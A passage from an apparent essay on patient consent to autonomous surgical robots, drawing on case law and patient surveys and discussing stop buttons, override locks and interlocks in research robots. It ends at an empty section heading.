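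She also argued that the doctors should have told her that a longer operation makes nerve damage more likely. The judges did not decide this point. They said that doctors need not pass on mere conjecture, even when using a new method, but may have to mention a suspicion once it is firm enough to matter to the patient's decision. A study that found more nerve damage with ROBODOC than with manual surgery appeared only in 2003, eight years after her operation.

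This ruling depends on the method being new, not on the robot's autonomy. A surgeon using a radically new hand tool would have to give the same warning, but one using a long-established milling robot would not. It can be hard to say when a method stops being new. *Haftung bei Neulandmethode* (2022) reports that, in a later case about an artificial spinal disc, the same court held that a treatment can count as new even if the device has a CE mark, the certification required for sale in the European Union. But not every change in a device's material makes the treatment new. A software update to an established robot could raise the same question. An update that lets the robot revise its own cuts seems much more like a new method than one that only changes the screen layout.

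A short record without accidents also does not settle whether a surgeon must disclose a risk. The Bundesgerichtshof's *VI ZR 198/09* (2010) concerned an injection near a spinal nerve that had not yet been reported to paralyse a patient. The court held that the lack of reported cases was not enough to dismiss paralysis as a merely theoretical risk that doctors need not mention. A surgeon who can see how a robot might cause a serious injury should therefore be slow to omit that risk just because the injury has not happened yet.

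### Is a hidden robot like a hidden surgeon?

A patient might object to not being told that a robot would operate, even if the operation went perfectly. The closest legal comparison is ghost surgery, in which someone other than the agreed surgeon operates without the patient's knowledge.

Thomas Perna, the patient in *Perna v. Pirozzi* (Supreme Court of New Jersey, 1983), had signed a form authorising Dr Pirozzi and his assistants to remove kidney stones. Two of Pirozzi's partners operated instead, while Pirozzi was off duty. The group routinely waited until just before surgery to decide who would operate, and did not tell patients. Perna learned of the switch when he returned to hospital with complications.

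The judges held that patients have the right to decide who operates on them as well as whether to have surgery. A surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits battery, which here means touching someone without permission. The patient doesn't have to prove that the surgeon was careless or even that the operation caused an injury. Pirozzi had not touched Perna, so the claim against him was that he had broken his duty to operate personally.

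The judges also quoted a 1982 American Medical Association opinion that requires surgeons to tell patients if a resident, a doctor still in specialist training, will operate under supervision. If the surgeon merely assists, the opinion treats the resident as the operating surgeon. One could say the same of a milling robot, since it cuts while the surgeon watches and the patient thinks the surgeon is cutting. *Ghost Surgery*, a legal commentary, notes that laypeople do not regard surgeons as interchangeable. It also notes that unconscious patients cannot detect a substitution, and they could not detect a robot either.

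The usual reply is that a robot is an instrument, so a surgeon who uses one is still performing the operation, as with a powered saw. In bone milling, the surgeon the patient chose also approves the cut, supervises it and completes the rest of the operation, whereas Pirozzi was absent throughout.

A later case from the New Jersey Superior Court's Appellate Division, *Walter Starozytnyk et al. v. Dr. Steven M. Reich* (2005), supports this reply. The patient said he had agreed to spinal surgery only because his surgeon, Reich, had promised that a particular vascular surgeon would take part. A different vascular surgeon took part instead. The judges held that Reich had not committed battery, because he had consent to operate and did so. They cited an earlier ruling that explained *Perna* as a case in which "a different person" performed the procedure. The patient's other claims failed because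 he could not show that the change of assistant had injured him.

A patient who discovered that a robot had milled her knee would probably have no claim for battery against the surgeon she had chosen, because a robot is not a different person. She would instead have to claim that the surgeon told her too little, and prove that this led to harm. This is an argument by analogy, not settled law, because both New Jersey cases involved only human surgeons.

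The reply also works better against a claim for battery than as a reason not to tell patients about the robot. A surgeon who calls the robot an instrument must still explain its risks and the alternatives. The comparison with a saw becomes less convincing as robots make more of the decisions. SRT-H, the robot that clipped and cut tubes on pig gallbladders, decided its next step every few seconds. In any case, the judges in *Perna* said that patients may agree to surgery by any member of a group, or by a supervised resident, as long as they know about it and the form records their decision. A surgeon can disclose a robot in the same simple way.

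### Can a patient agree to decisions that nobody can specify yet?

Patients may seem unable to give informed consent to the use of a robot if nobody can predict exactly how it will replan its movements or explain them afterwards.

Patients already consent to operations whose details nobody can predict. A surgeon may have to work around unexpected scar tissue, and could not describe each movement in advance. The Bundesgerichtshof requires doctors to explain chances and risks only in broad terms, even for a new method, and the judges in *Montgomery* warned against overwhelming patients with technical information. Patients need to know what task the robot will perform, what limits are placed on it, how well it has performed before and what happens if it fails. They can judge these without knowing why the software selects one stitch over another.

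A surgeon can tell patients how well a robot is likely to perform only if it has a record of past performance. Surgeons have usually done many similar operations, but a new robot such as SRT-H may have had only a handful of ex vivo tests. A robot's record may also become outdated when its maker changes the software. When evidence is this scarce, a patient can agree to join an early trial, but only if the surgeon says plainly that nobody knows the failure rate.

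Some decisions depend on what the patient values. Suppose a surgeon could remove all of a tumour only by cutting a nerve that moves the patient's face. One patient might accept the paralysis to reduce the risk that the cancer returns, while another would not. Predicting the outcome more accurately would not show the robot which option this patient would choose. General permission for the robot to "make decisions as needed" is therefore enough for small adjustments to a needle's path, but not for a choice like this. The surgeon should discuss foreseeable choices like this beforehand and make sure the robot stops to let a person decide if an unexpected one arises.

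### What 50 patients at Vanderbilt wanted

Patients seem to draw a similar distinction. *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 50 adults who had undergone surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers described a semi-autonomous robot as one that can perform certain actions without the surgeon's control. None of the patients was deciding about a real operation with such a robot.

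The hospital had 25,056 eligible patients, almost all with an email address. The researchers contacted 572 of them, assessed 121 and interviewed 50, or about 9% of those contacted. They deliberately recruited more women and people from minority groups. Of the participants interviewed, 62% were women, 52% were White and 42% were Black, and the median age was 53. The interviews took place by video call between April and July 2025 and typically lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Each participant received a $50 gift card.

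The interviewer first described current surgical robots and the semi-autonomous ones in development, including several of their benefits. On a five-point scale, 56% of patients then said they would be "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. The researchers counted "somewhat willing" as low willingness, so not all of the other 44% were opposed.

Patients' willingness depended on what the robot would control. Only 14% were highly willing if it controlled decisions that could cause a disability. For control of the instruments, the figure is 46% in the abstract but 43% in the results section. The paper does not explain the difference, though 43% is possible only if at least one of the 50 patients did not answer.

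The researchers also asked about changes of plan, such as halting the procedure, and about considering the patient's preferences. They give no percentage for halting in the text. For patient preferences, 32% supported giving the robot a high level of control, compared with 38% for instruments. These figures come from a separate question about how much control the robot should have, so they do not measure willingness to have the surgery. Nearly all patients wanted surgeons to have a high level of control over all six areas the researchers asked about. Patients rated surgeons and robots separately, so some may have wanted both to have a lot of control.

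The patients were much more united about disclosure. All but one wanted to know how the robot would be used.

| Information | Patients who said they needed it |
|---|---|
| How the robot will be used in the surgery | 98% |
| Risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The team's experience with robot-assisted surgery | 86% |
| Evidence that semi-autonomous robots work | 78% |
| Whether the robot's training will use the patient's data | 76% |
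| The robot's level of autonomy | 74% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a system failure | 74% |
| Alternatives to using a robot | 74% |
| How many times this robot has performed the surgery | 70% |
| The limits of what the robot can do | 60% |
| Payments to the robot's maker by the surgeon or hospital | 22% |

More patients asked about the robot's role than about its level of autonomy, which suggests that surgeons should describe what the robot will do before mentioning how autonomous it is.

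Every patient expected the surgeon to be physically present, even while the robot was operating. They wanted the surgeon to supervise, adapt to changes and take over if necessary. One 53-year-old woman feared a glitch that "might make it too late for the surgeon to correct". Others worried that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the skill to finish an operation themselves. But some patients saw advantages. One man, whose surgeon had several operations to do before his, thought a robot could reduce the effects of fatigue.

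Patients also compared a robot with a trainee, without any legal prompting. They felt they should know who or what would operate and be able to refuse.

Wu, Varnado and colleagues acknowledge that patients at one hospital may not represent those elsewhere, and that recruiting by email may have favoured people with better access to technology. The choices were also hypothetical, and hearing about the benefits at the start may have made patients more willing. The percentages are therefore rough, but the gap between 14% and 56% is large. Almost all respondents also wanted to know the robot's role, and only a very unusual sample would produce that result by accident.

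### Many patients overestimate what the robot does

A second survey found that patients may misunderstand surgical robots before the surgeon mentions them. Watkins, Skaggs and Mikhail (2026), in *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, surveyed 116 spine patients at one medical centre between May 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 101 were attending a first consultation and 15 had already had robotic surgery.

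When the survey asked how much of the surgery the robot could perform, 69% of patients answered most or all of it, including 17% who answered all. Surgeons use spine robots mainly to plan the operation, line up the path for a screw and help place implants. The question's wording may have exaggerated the misunderstanding, because patients could have been thinking about what a robot might be capable of rather than what it does now. But lack of education does not explain the misunderstanding, since 72% of the patients had at least a bachelor's degree.

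Having the operation did not reliably correct the mistake. Eight of the 15 patients who had undergone robotic surgery believed that the robot could do most or all of the operation, and three were unsure whether their surgeon had used a robot. At Vanderbilt, eight of the 50 patients did not know whether their previous surgery had involved one. These numbers are small, but a signed form seems to be poor evidence that a patient understood the robot's role.

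When Watkins and colleagues asked patients to choose between otherwise identical operations by surgeons they trusted, 73% had no preference about the robot, 16% preferred it and 11% preferred surgery without it. A surgeon who had not told a patient about the robot might argue from this result that a reasonable patient would attach little significance to it. However, the question assumed that the risks were the same with or without the robot, and a real patient would want to ask about any difference. It also concerned robots that assist the surgeon, not ones that cut on their own.

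The two surveys are compatible, because people often want information that would not change their decision. In court, a patient could use the Vanderbilt answers to argue that the surgeon should have described the robot's role, while the surgeon could use the spine survey to argue that the patient would have gone ahead anyway. Neither survey would settle a case about a particular person and robot.

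Patients may overestimate the robot's role or not realize that a robot will be involved at all, so a good explanation has to cover what both the surgeon and the robot will do.

### A model disclosure for one step

The following explanation is for a knee replacement in which a robot mills the bone. It covers the robot's role, the surgeon's presence, known and unknown risks, experience, and the alternative. The surgeon would fill in the words in italics and change anything not true of the robot or hospital. For example, a surgeon who no longer performs the manual operation should say so and offer a referral. The surgeon should then ask the patient to describe the plan in their own words, because a signature would not reveal a misunderstanding.

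> I recommend using a robot for one part of your knee replacement. I will open your knee, fit the new joint and close the wound myself. In between, the robot will cut the bone to shape. For about *number* minutes, it will move the cutter without my hand guiding it. Before it starts, I will check the cutting plan against your knee and approve it. If the plan needs to change, the robot must wait until I approve the new one. I will stay in the room, watch the cutter and be able to stop it. I might not notice a problem immediately, so the robot could damage bone, a nerve or other tissue before I stop it. If it breaks down, I will finish with hand tools, which may make the operation longer. Our team has done this operation with this robot *number* times, and I have done it *number* times. We had to finish by hand in *number* cases, and *number* patients had serious complications. This is still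 a new method, so it may have risks that nobody knows about yet. The robot's maker *will or will not* use data from your operation to improve its software. You do not have to agree to the robot. I can cut the bone with hand tools instead. Compared with the robot, the benefits and risks of doing that are *benefits and risks*. If you choose hand tools, you will get the same care before and after the operation. You can take time to decide, and you can change your mind after signing by telling me or anyone on the team before you go to sleep.

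## Can a patient change or stop the operation once it has begun?

A patient who is awake can withdraw consent during an operation, and the surgeon must then stop unless stopping would be dangerous. But with eye lasers and hair-transplant robots, the staff operate the stop controls, so the patient depends on them to act on an objection. A patient under general anaesthetic cannot object and has to rely on instructions given beforehand.

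### What counts as withdrawing consent

The leading Canadian case arose from an X-ray test on an awake patient. Bélanger-Hardy (1993), in *Le consentement aux actes médicaux et le droit à l'autodétermination*, recounts what happened to Giovanna Ciarlariello, a 49-year-old hospital worker in Toronto with bleeding around her brain. In December 1980, doctors looking for a burst aneurysm passed a thin tube through her groin and injected dye into the arteries leading to her brain. At the third artery she cried out, began breathing very fast and told them to stop, which they did. About ten minutes later, with her right hand still weak, a doctor told her that only one artery remained and that it would take five minutes. She said they could go ahead. The last injection caused an extremely rare reaction to the dye, which left her almost completely paralysed.

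In *Ciarlariello et al. v. Schacter et al* (1993), the Supreme Court of Canada held that doctors must stop when a patient withdraws consent, unless stopping would seriously endanger the patient. The patient may agree to resume, but the doctors must first explain any material change in the risks or in anything else that could affect the decision. The lower appeal court had treated carrying on as a matter of medical judgment, but the Supreme Court put the patient's right to decide first. Ciarlariello's estate still lost because the doctors had stopped when she asked and she had then given informed consent to the last injection.

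The same duty should apply when a patient has stopped a robot. If the robot has lost its alignment with the patient's body, or the surgeon now wants to finish by hand, the patient needs to know that before agreeing to continue.

In *Mims v. Boland* (1964), the Georgia Court of Appeals set a test that is much harder for patients to meet. A woman with a colostomy, a surgical opening from the bowel through the abdomen, had agreed to a barium enema for an examination. She testified that she tried to take the tube from the technician's hand, said she could not take any more barium and begged the staff not to give it. The judges found no earlier case in any jurisdiction about withdrawing consent partway through a procedure. They held that the patient's words or actions must come from a clear and rational mind and leave no reasonable doubt that she is withdrawing consent. It must also be medically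 feasible to stop without harming her life or health. The patient must prove both, and the second requires medical evidence.

The woman lost on both. The judges took her pleas as protests about pain and how the staff were doing the procedure, and no doctor had testified that they could safely have stopped. Many people would think a patient in pain can't be any clearer than begging staff not to give any more. A surgeon and patient can avoid such disputes by agreeing beforehand on a word or hand signal that means "stop", which nobody could later describe as a complaint about discomfort.

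The two courts also differ on when a doctor may continue. The Georgia court allows it if stopping would harm the patient's health, while the Canadian court requires the danger to be serious. Bélanger-Hardy argues for reading even the Canadian exception narrowly. A doctor may close an open wound or take out a tube, but in her view the exception does not let the doctor continue the treatment against the patient's wishes.

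Knee replacement shows why the exception is necessary. Some patients have the operation under a spinal anaesthetic, which numbs the lower body but can leave them awake. If such a patient says "stop" when the robot has milled half the bone, the surgeon cannot send her home with an open knee. But she may object only to the robot, in which case the surgeon can stop it and finish with hand tools. The danger of leaving the knee unfinished then does not justify letting the robot continue.

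Sedation makes it harder to judge when to stop and when to resume. The Canadian judges acknowledged that it can be hard to tell whether a sedated patient is capable of withdrawing consent, and they treated expert evidence on this as relevant but not decisive. Bélanger-Hardy advises doctors to stop if they have the slightest doubt. That seems right for a robot too, provided it can pause safely, because a needless pause usually delays surgery by a few minutes, while an unwanted cut may be permanent.

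A sedated patient's agreement to resume deserves more suspicion. Ciarlariello was drowsy and seemed to understand little English when she signed a consent form before her first test, so one of her doctors tore it up. Bélanger-Hardy questions how freely Ciarlariello later agreed to resume, since she was lying on the table with a tube in her groin, surrounded by staff, minutes after a frightening episode. Bélanger-Hardy would have preferred the doctors to leave the room while a social worker, a patient representative or Ciarlariello's daughter explained the choice. She concedes that critics may call this idealistic and costly. A cheaper improvement is to ask "Do you want to continue or stop?" instead of "Can we continue?"

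### Stopping a robot while awake

In laser eye surgery, the patient lies with her head in a headrest while an instrument holds her eyelids open. According to Alcon's *WaveLight EX500 Patient Information Booklet*, she is given numbing drops and sometimes a mild sedative, and she looks at a blinking light while the laser works for about a minute. The booklet's account of the day of surgery describes no control that would let her stop the laser.

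A patient having laser eye surgery could stop the laser by looking away, but this is a poor way to object because the staff could easily mistake a deliberate refusal for a lapse of attention. A tracker detects where the eye is pointing and follows its small movements, so the laser keeps working through them. If the eye moves too far, the tracker interrupts the procedure and the doctor reminds the patient to look at the green light. Innolitics' *WaveLight ALLEGRETTO WAVE Excimer Laser System* describes the same kind of interruption on an earlier model.

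A patient who keeps her eye still and says "stop" has no direct effect on the laser. Someone has to hear her, understand that she is withdrawing consent and use the controls. On one eye laser from 1999, the operator activates the beam with a foot pedal, according to Innolitics. Alcon's 2011 manual for LenSx, another eye laser, lists a footswitch and an emergency off switch among the safety features but no control for the patient.

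If the patient objects after the surgeon has opened the flap in her cornea, the surgeon may certainly fold it back. Finishing the laser treatment is harder to justify. Under the Canadian rule, the surgeon could finish only if an incomplete correction would seriously endanger her, whereas a patient suing in Georgia would have to prove that stopping would not have harmed her. Surgeons sometimes treat both eyes in one session, and they can easily ask the patient after the first eye whether she wants to go on.

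Patients having a robotic hair transplant are also usually awake, under local anaesthetic. Bernstein Medical's *Robotic FUE Hair Transplant Glossary* describes red emergency stop buttons near the physician and the operator of the ARTAS robot. Pressing one retracts the needle and cuts power to the arm's motors. The glossary lists no button for the patient. The patient may not be able to stop the robot by moving either, because ARTAS follows the patient's movements.

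Stopping a hair transplant should rarely be dangerous, so the surgeon would have little reason to refuse. In a study that the FDA (2018) considered when clearing a new version of ARTAS, the robot implanted 70 follicles in nine minutes, about one every eight seconds. An operator who reacted promptly could therefore stop it within a follicle or two. The patient might end up with less hair than planned and lose some follicles that the robot had already removed, but she is entitled to accept those losses.

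Other robots make it harder for the patient to be heard. Someone having a dental implant cannot speak clearly with a robotic drill in her mouth, so she and the dentist need to agree on a hand signal. In radiosurgery, the staff leave the room to avoid the radiation and have to watch and listen from outside.

The person at the controls must act on the patient's objection, and any other staff member who hears it should pass it on at once. The surgeon has this duty even when the robot is doing the cutting. When patients compare the robot to a hidden surgeon, surgeons may argue that it is only their instrument. If it is, letting it continue after a patient has withdrawn consent is no different from continuing by hand.

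Giving patients their own stop control is feasible. During focused ultrasound treatment for tremor, which heats a small target in the brain, awake patients commonly hold a button that stops the energy. The button lets them stop the machine without anyone having to interpret a cry of pain. A similar button could be a problem on a robot that is dangerous to halt abruptly, and a frightened patient might press it by accident. Designers could address both problems by making the button request a pause at the next safe point, after which the surgeon would ask the patient what she wants. For hair transplants, where the robot handles one follicle at a time, there seems to be no good reason to leave the button out.

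### Who decides for an unconscious patient

When a patient is under general anaesthetic, decisions about changing or stopping the operation fall mainly to the surgical team, because they are in the room and the surgeon has discussed the operation with the patient.

A relative can decide for an unconscious patient only if local law gives them that authority or the patient appointed them in a document. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Cuthbertson v. Rasouli* (2013), doctors wanted to withdraw life support from an unconscious man because they believed they had exhausted all appropriate treatment. His substitute decision-maker refused, and the court held that Ontario's statute required the doctors to obtain consent. The case did not concern surgery, but it shows that an authorised proxy can have power over what doctors do to an unconscious patient.

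In practice, a proxy has less power during surgery. The proxy is rarely in the operating room and cannot stop an instrument that is already moving. General anaesthetic also wears off, so if a new decision can safely wait, the surgeon should finish what the patient agreed to and ask her when she wakes up.

If the decision cannot wait, a surgeon may sometimes go beyond the agreed operation. Bélanger-Hardy quotes the conditions an Ontario court adopted for emergency treatment without consent. The patient must be unable to decide and have no authorised proxy available, and delay must appear to risk serious injury or death. The treatment must also be one that a reasonable person would consent to in the circumstances, and that this patient probably would consent to as well.

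Convenience does not justify going beyond what a patient agreed to. In one Canadian case, a woman had signed a form permitting whatever was "immediately necessary" during her operation. The doctor had to stitch an area near her left fallopian tube and worried that this might make a later pregnancy dangerous, so he clipped her tubes, leaving her infertile. The court found for the woman because the danger lay in a future pregnancy, and she could have decided what to do about it after waking up.

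The Georgia judges listed several older American cases in which surgeons had exceeded their patients' consent. In *Mohr v. Williams*, a patient had agreed to surgery on her right ear, but once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and operated on that one instead. Even if his judgment was right, he needed her consent to operate on the left ear.

### Can the surgeon's discretion extend to the robot?

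A patient's consent to small adjustments does not let the robot remove another organ, even if it could do so safely and there was good evidence that the removal would help.

Extending an operation under the emergency conditions requires someone to judge both the danger and the patient's likely wishes. A robot might eventually estimate the danger better than a surgeon, but evidence of the patient's wishes may come from a conversation in the clinic that nobody entered into the software. A person must also find out whether a proxy is available.

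The courts in these cases decided what doctors may do, and none of them gave this discretion to a machine. A robot can still propose an extension, and the surgeon can approve it after checking that the conditions are met. The permission then rests on the surgeon's judgment as usual, unless the approval is only a formality.

### When the robot's best option is one the patient refused

Suppose a future robot is removing a diseased section of bowel and joining the healthy ends. Before the operation, the patient refused a stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. Her surgeon explained that without one the join might leak, which could kill her, and she accepted the risk. During the operation, the robot detects a poorer blood supply than expected from the scans, and its software now ranks a stoma as the safest option.

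Engineers could design the robot to proceed with the option it ranks highest. This is the quickest design, and it might give the patient the best chance of avoiding a leak, but she would wake up with the stoma she had refused. In *Rolater v. Strain*, one of the cases on the Georgia court's list, a surgeon exceeded a patient's express prohibitions. A surgeon who let the robot make the stoma would be in much the same position. The software ranks the options by surgical risk, but the patient had already decided to accept a higher risk to avoid a stoma.

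The robot could instead pause and show the surgeon what it has found. The surgeon might remember details the software lacks, such as the patient saying she could tolerate a stoma for a few weeks but not for life. There might also be a third option that the software did not evaluate. But a pause protects the patient only if the surgeon knows about the refusal and respects it. A tired surgeon who sees "stoma recommended" on the screen could approve it without checking the notes.

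The surgeon also may not override a clear refusal just because the robot's option is safer. In *Malette v. Shulman*, an unconscious woman was carrying a card that refused blood transfusions on religious grounds. A doctor gave her blood anyway, believing it would save her life, and the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld a $20,000 award against him. The surgeon cannot rely on the emergency conditions here either, because nobody can say that the patient would probably have consented to something she had refused.

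A third design treats the recorded refusal as a fixed limit. The team enters it before surgery, and the robot cannot make a stoma however highly the software ranks that option. This protects the patient if the surgeon forgets the refusal or the software overrates the option. But the protection can fail if someone records the wrong procedure or misses a change of mind on the morning of surgery. Software can block a specific action such as making a stoma, but it cannot reliably apply a request like "nothing that would stop me working". When one option is blocked, the robot might also choose another that the patient would have disliked even more.

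The best arrangement combines a limit on what the robot may do with a pause for the surgeon to decide. The robot should never carry out the refused procedure itself. If it ranks that procedure as the best option, it should stop and alert the surgeon, displaying the patient's refusal beside the recommendation. The surgeon could lift the limit only if they find that the refusal does not apply, for instance because the patient withdrew it that morning or had refused only a permanent stoma. Disagreeing with the patient's decision would not be sufficient grounds. If the refusal does apply, the surgeon must choose from the remaining options, including the riskier join that the patient accepted.

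This arrangement takes time, and a pause could harm a patient who is bleeding. The team can reduce the delay by recording beforehand which alternatives she would accept and which she refuses. The surgeon should read the list back to her on the day of the operation, while she can still correct it.

### Does the patient lose agency to the robot?

One objection to robot autonomy is that it takes away the last of the patient's agency. While she is unconscious and the surgeon she trusted only watches, a robot she has never met may make choices she would have rejected.

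Defenders of the robot can reply that an anaesthetised patient cannot directly control or stop a human surgeon either. The human surgeons in *Mohr* and *Rolater* ignored what their patients had agreed to.

The reply is correct about direct control, but patients also exercise agency through other people. A surgeon operating by hand who remembers the patient's refusal can honor it by not making the cut. When a robot is operating, the surgeon has to notice what it is about to do, recognize that the patient refused it, and intervene in time. If the surgeon cannot do this, the robot's autonomy weakens the patient's agency, even though the patient never had direct control. This may be part of why every patient interviewed at Vanderbilt expected the surgeon to be physically present.

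A robot could also protect a patient's wishes better than a surgeon, who can forget a refusal or decide to ignore it. The robot would not carry out a forbidden step, provided someone had asked the patient what she refuses and programmed that limit correctly.

The reply fails altogether for patients who are awake. When a patient tells a surgeon working by hand to stop, she is speaking to the person holding the instrument. If a robot is operating, the surgeon must also reach a pedal or button to stop it, unless the patient has one of her own.

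## How do stop controls and override locks work?

Surgical robots can have several kinds of control that stop them or keep them from starting. A person operates some of these, such as a pedal or a red button, while others act automatically, for example when an instrument presses too hard. An override lock keeps the robot from starting or resuming a step until an authorised person approves it. All of these controls can fail, and a robot that stops at the wrong moment can harm the patient.

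### The main controls

| Control | What triggers it | What the robot does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held enabling switch | The operator lets go of a pedal or button | Stops, and stays still until the operator presses again | The operator keeps pressing without paying attention |
| Emergency stop | Someone presses a button | Brakes, and may then lose power | Nobody can reach the button, or the signal arrives late |
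| Force limit | The measured force passes a threshold | Halts so that the surgeon can take over | A sharp or heated tool does damage with very little force |
| Forbidden region | The instrument reaches a boundary | Slows down, stops or refuses to go further | The tissue has moved, so the boundary is in the wrong place |
| Independent watchdog program | A separate program detects abnormal force, speed or vibration | Stops, whatever the main program commands | The robot cuts the wrong tissue smoothly, so nothing looks abnormal |
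| Confirmation between steps | The robot finishes a step | Waits for approval | The surgeon approves without checking |
| Latch | Another control stops the robot | Stays stopped until a person clears it | Someone clears it without finding the cause |

What a stop button does depends on the robot. Engineers distinguish three categories of stop. In category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In category 1, it brakes under control and then loses power. In category 2, it brakes but keeps its motors on to hold its position. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), a study of industrial robots, notes that the robots' actual stops did not exactly match these categories. A surgical team therefore needs to know whether its robot will hold still or lose power when someone presses the button.

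*ARTS* (Ge, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-arm research robot with two kinds of stop. A button at the supervisor's desk works independently of the software and brings all three arms to a category 2 stop, in which they hold their position. Each arm also has an emergency stop that cuts its power. But the generator for the electrosurgical tools, which cut tissue with electric current, has its own power switch. If the current is on when the arms stop, a tool could keep burning the tissue it touches.

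Ge and colleagues measured how far an instrument travelled after someone pressed the supervisor's button. It moved another 0.72 mm when travelling at 10 mm per second and 7.76 mm at 100 mm per second. Each distance is roughly what the tool covers at that speed in 0.07 to 0.08 seconds. The figures come from the arm's own stop report and don't include the time a person needs to notice a problem and reach the button.

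The same robot shows a weakness of controls that require the operator to be present. A pedal at the surgeon's console works only while a sensor in the headset detects the surgeon's head. The sensor takes a noticeable time to register that the surgeon has left, and the instrument can still move during this delay, which Ge and colleagues did not measure. Even a perfect sensor would show only that the surgeon was at the console, and a surgeon can hold down a pedal throughout a long automatic step while looking at something else.

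A request to stop can also fail to reach the motors. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), an analysis of a robot used around breast imaging, lists several ways this could happen, such as speech recognition missing the word "stop" or a frozen screen delaying a click. The analysis recommends giving people several ways to stop the robot, at least one of which meets safety standards and does not depend on the screen. This would matter especially for a patient who is awake but can only use her voice to stop the robot.

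Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAssist*, combined a forbidden region, a watchdog and a latch in a humanoid robot that fetches supplies and hands them to a surgeon. They tested the robot only in simulated surgery, and it does not operate on patients, but a surgical robot could use the same logic. As the humanoid approaches the surgeon's protected area, the software multiplies its normal walking speed by a factor that falls from 1 towards 0, and the speed is zero at the boundary and inside it. If the protected area shifts to include the robot, the robot therefore cannot walk out.

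The watchdog monitors forces and joint movements separately from the program that plans the robot's tasks, and it can overrule that program. Once it detects a fault, the latch follows a simple rule:

> stopped now = fault now OR (stopped a moment ago AND no reset signal)

A person has to send a reset signal before the robot can restart, even after the fault has cleared. The reset has no effect while the fault continues. Industrial safety standards contain a similar rule against automatic restart. The rule is useful in surgery because a brief fault, such as a spike in force, may mean that the tissue has moved and the old plan is wrong.

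### Automatic aortic repair in four patients

Researchers have used several of these controls together in patients with an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that can burst. Surgeons can repair the aneurysm from the inside by passing a folded stent graft, a fabric tube on a metal frame, through an artery in the groin and opening it across the bulge. Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) report in *Unleashing the Potential* that a robot did much of this work automatically in four patients in Shanghai between February and April 2022. All four had given informed consent.

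An experienced doctor planned each operation from a scan, using software that calculated how far each wire, catheter and graft had to travel. Surgeons set the distances, speeds and angles for a series of steps, which the robot then carried out. For example, it advanced the graft at 10 mm per second, slowed to 1 mm per second near the target and then opened the graft.

After each step, the robot waited for the surgeon to click a confirm button. Liang and colleagues say that the robot could have run the steps continuously, and that they added the confirmation for ethical and safety reasons. Without the confirmation, the robot would move in the same way, but the surgeon would authorise a whole sequence at once.

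The robot also halted if the force on a device exceeded 2 newtons, roughly the weight of a 200-gram object. The researchers chose this limit to let devices advance smoothly without piercing the artery wall. The console had a physical and an on-screen emergency stop. The surgeon could take over at any time and later return the robot to automatic mode.

The surgeons did several parts of the operation by hand. They punctured the arteries in both groins, loaded each new device into the robot and moved its tip to the starting point. After the robot opened the main graft, they guided a wire into the opening for its second leg. The robot then delivered and opened the piece that fits there.

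All four grafts ended up in the right place. Later scans showed no blood leaking into the aneurysms, and the patients had no major complications. The operations took 75 to 178 minutes, with an average of 110. No automatic step needed extra manual intervention, so the operations did not test whether a surgeon could take over successfully after something had gone wrong.

Four successes in four patients are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 53% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers also selected patients with suitable arteries. They report that none had a "hostile neck", meaning a difficult stretch of artery above the bulge, but one patient's artery was 29.7 mm wide there, over the 28 mm limit in their definition.

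The study had no control group treated at the same time. Its main comparison is between automatic repairs on four 3D-printed silicone models, which took an average of 128 minutes, and earlier operations on real patients in which surgeons steered the robot by hand, which took an average of 180 minutes. A model doesn't bleed or need an anaesthetic, so the difference does not show that automation saves time in people.

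Liang and colleagues also suggest that automation makes the surgeon's experience matter less, because all four operations succeeded under the supervision of doctors with varying experience. The study cannot establish this, because it included only four operations and an experienced doctor did all the planning. Two of the researchers are inventors on patents for the robot.

### The kidney robot's four interlocks

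The aortic robot followed distances that surgeons had set before the operation. A robot that removes a tumour has to revise its plan as it cuts, because each cut changes the shape of the tissue. In *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*, Kilmer, Henrich and colleagues (2026) built such a robot for kidney tumours. One arm cuts with an electrosurgical needle while the other lifts the tumour with a suction cup. They tested the robot on hydrogel models, which were made from patients' scans and did not bleed. It has not yet removed a tumour from an animal or a patient.

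The robot has four interlocks, safeguards that prevent or stop a dangerous action:

1. **Physical disconnection.** An assistant can switch off the connection that carries commands to the arms, which then hold still. The assistant can also unplug the cutting tool.
2. **Immediate halt.** The supervisor can shut down the program that drives the arms. A watchdog then applies a controlled stop within 0.002 seconds on one arm and 0.008 seconds on the other. This works even if the planning software is in the middle of a step.
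3. **Speed limits.** The arms can move at up to 60 mm per second in open space, but only 5 mm per second near tissue and 2 mm per second while cutting, which gives the supervisor a few seconds to react.
4. **Plan approval.** The supervisor sees every planned cut on a screen, and the cutting arm does not move until the supervisor approves it. If the supervisor rejects the plan, the robot scans the kidney again and makes a new one.

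Stopping the arms does not turn off the cutting current, so a full emergency stop may need both the supervisor at the computer and the assistant at the power cable. That can work in a laboratory, but a robot for patients should have one button that stops the arms and turns off the current.

In these tests, the robot removed eight tumours with 77 cuts, none of which entered a tumour. The supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times, when the robot's reconstruction of the kidney differed substantially from what the supervisor could see. If each request rejected one plan, the supervisor withheld approval from about one plan in five.

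A simpler version of the robot lacked this check. It scanned the kidney once at the start and assumed that the tumour would keep its shape, and the supervisor could not ask for a new plan based on a fresh scan. The robot cut into the tumour in three of four attempts. In the fourth, the supervisor halted it because the cutting tip had come too close to the suction cup.

This was the only emergency halt in the 12 attempts with either version. The supervisor could have used the same control in the three failed attempts, but the tumour's edge was hidden under other tissue. Kilmer and colleagues point out that in a real patient, a cut into a tumour may go unnoticed until a laboratory examines the tissue hours or days later. A fresh scan and a plan the supervisor can check might prevent an error like this, but a faster stop button would not help.

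### Why stopping is not always safe

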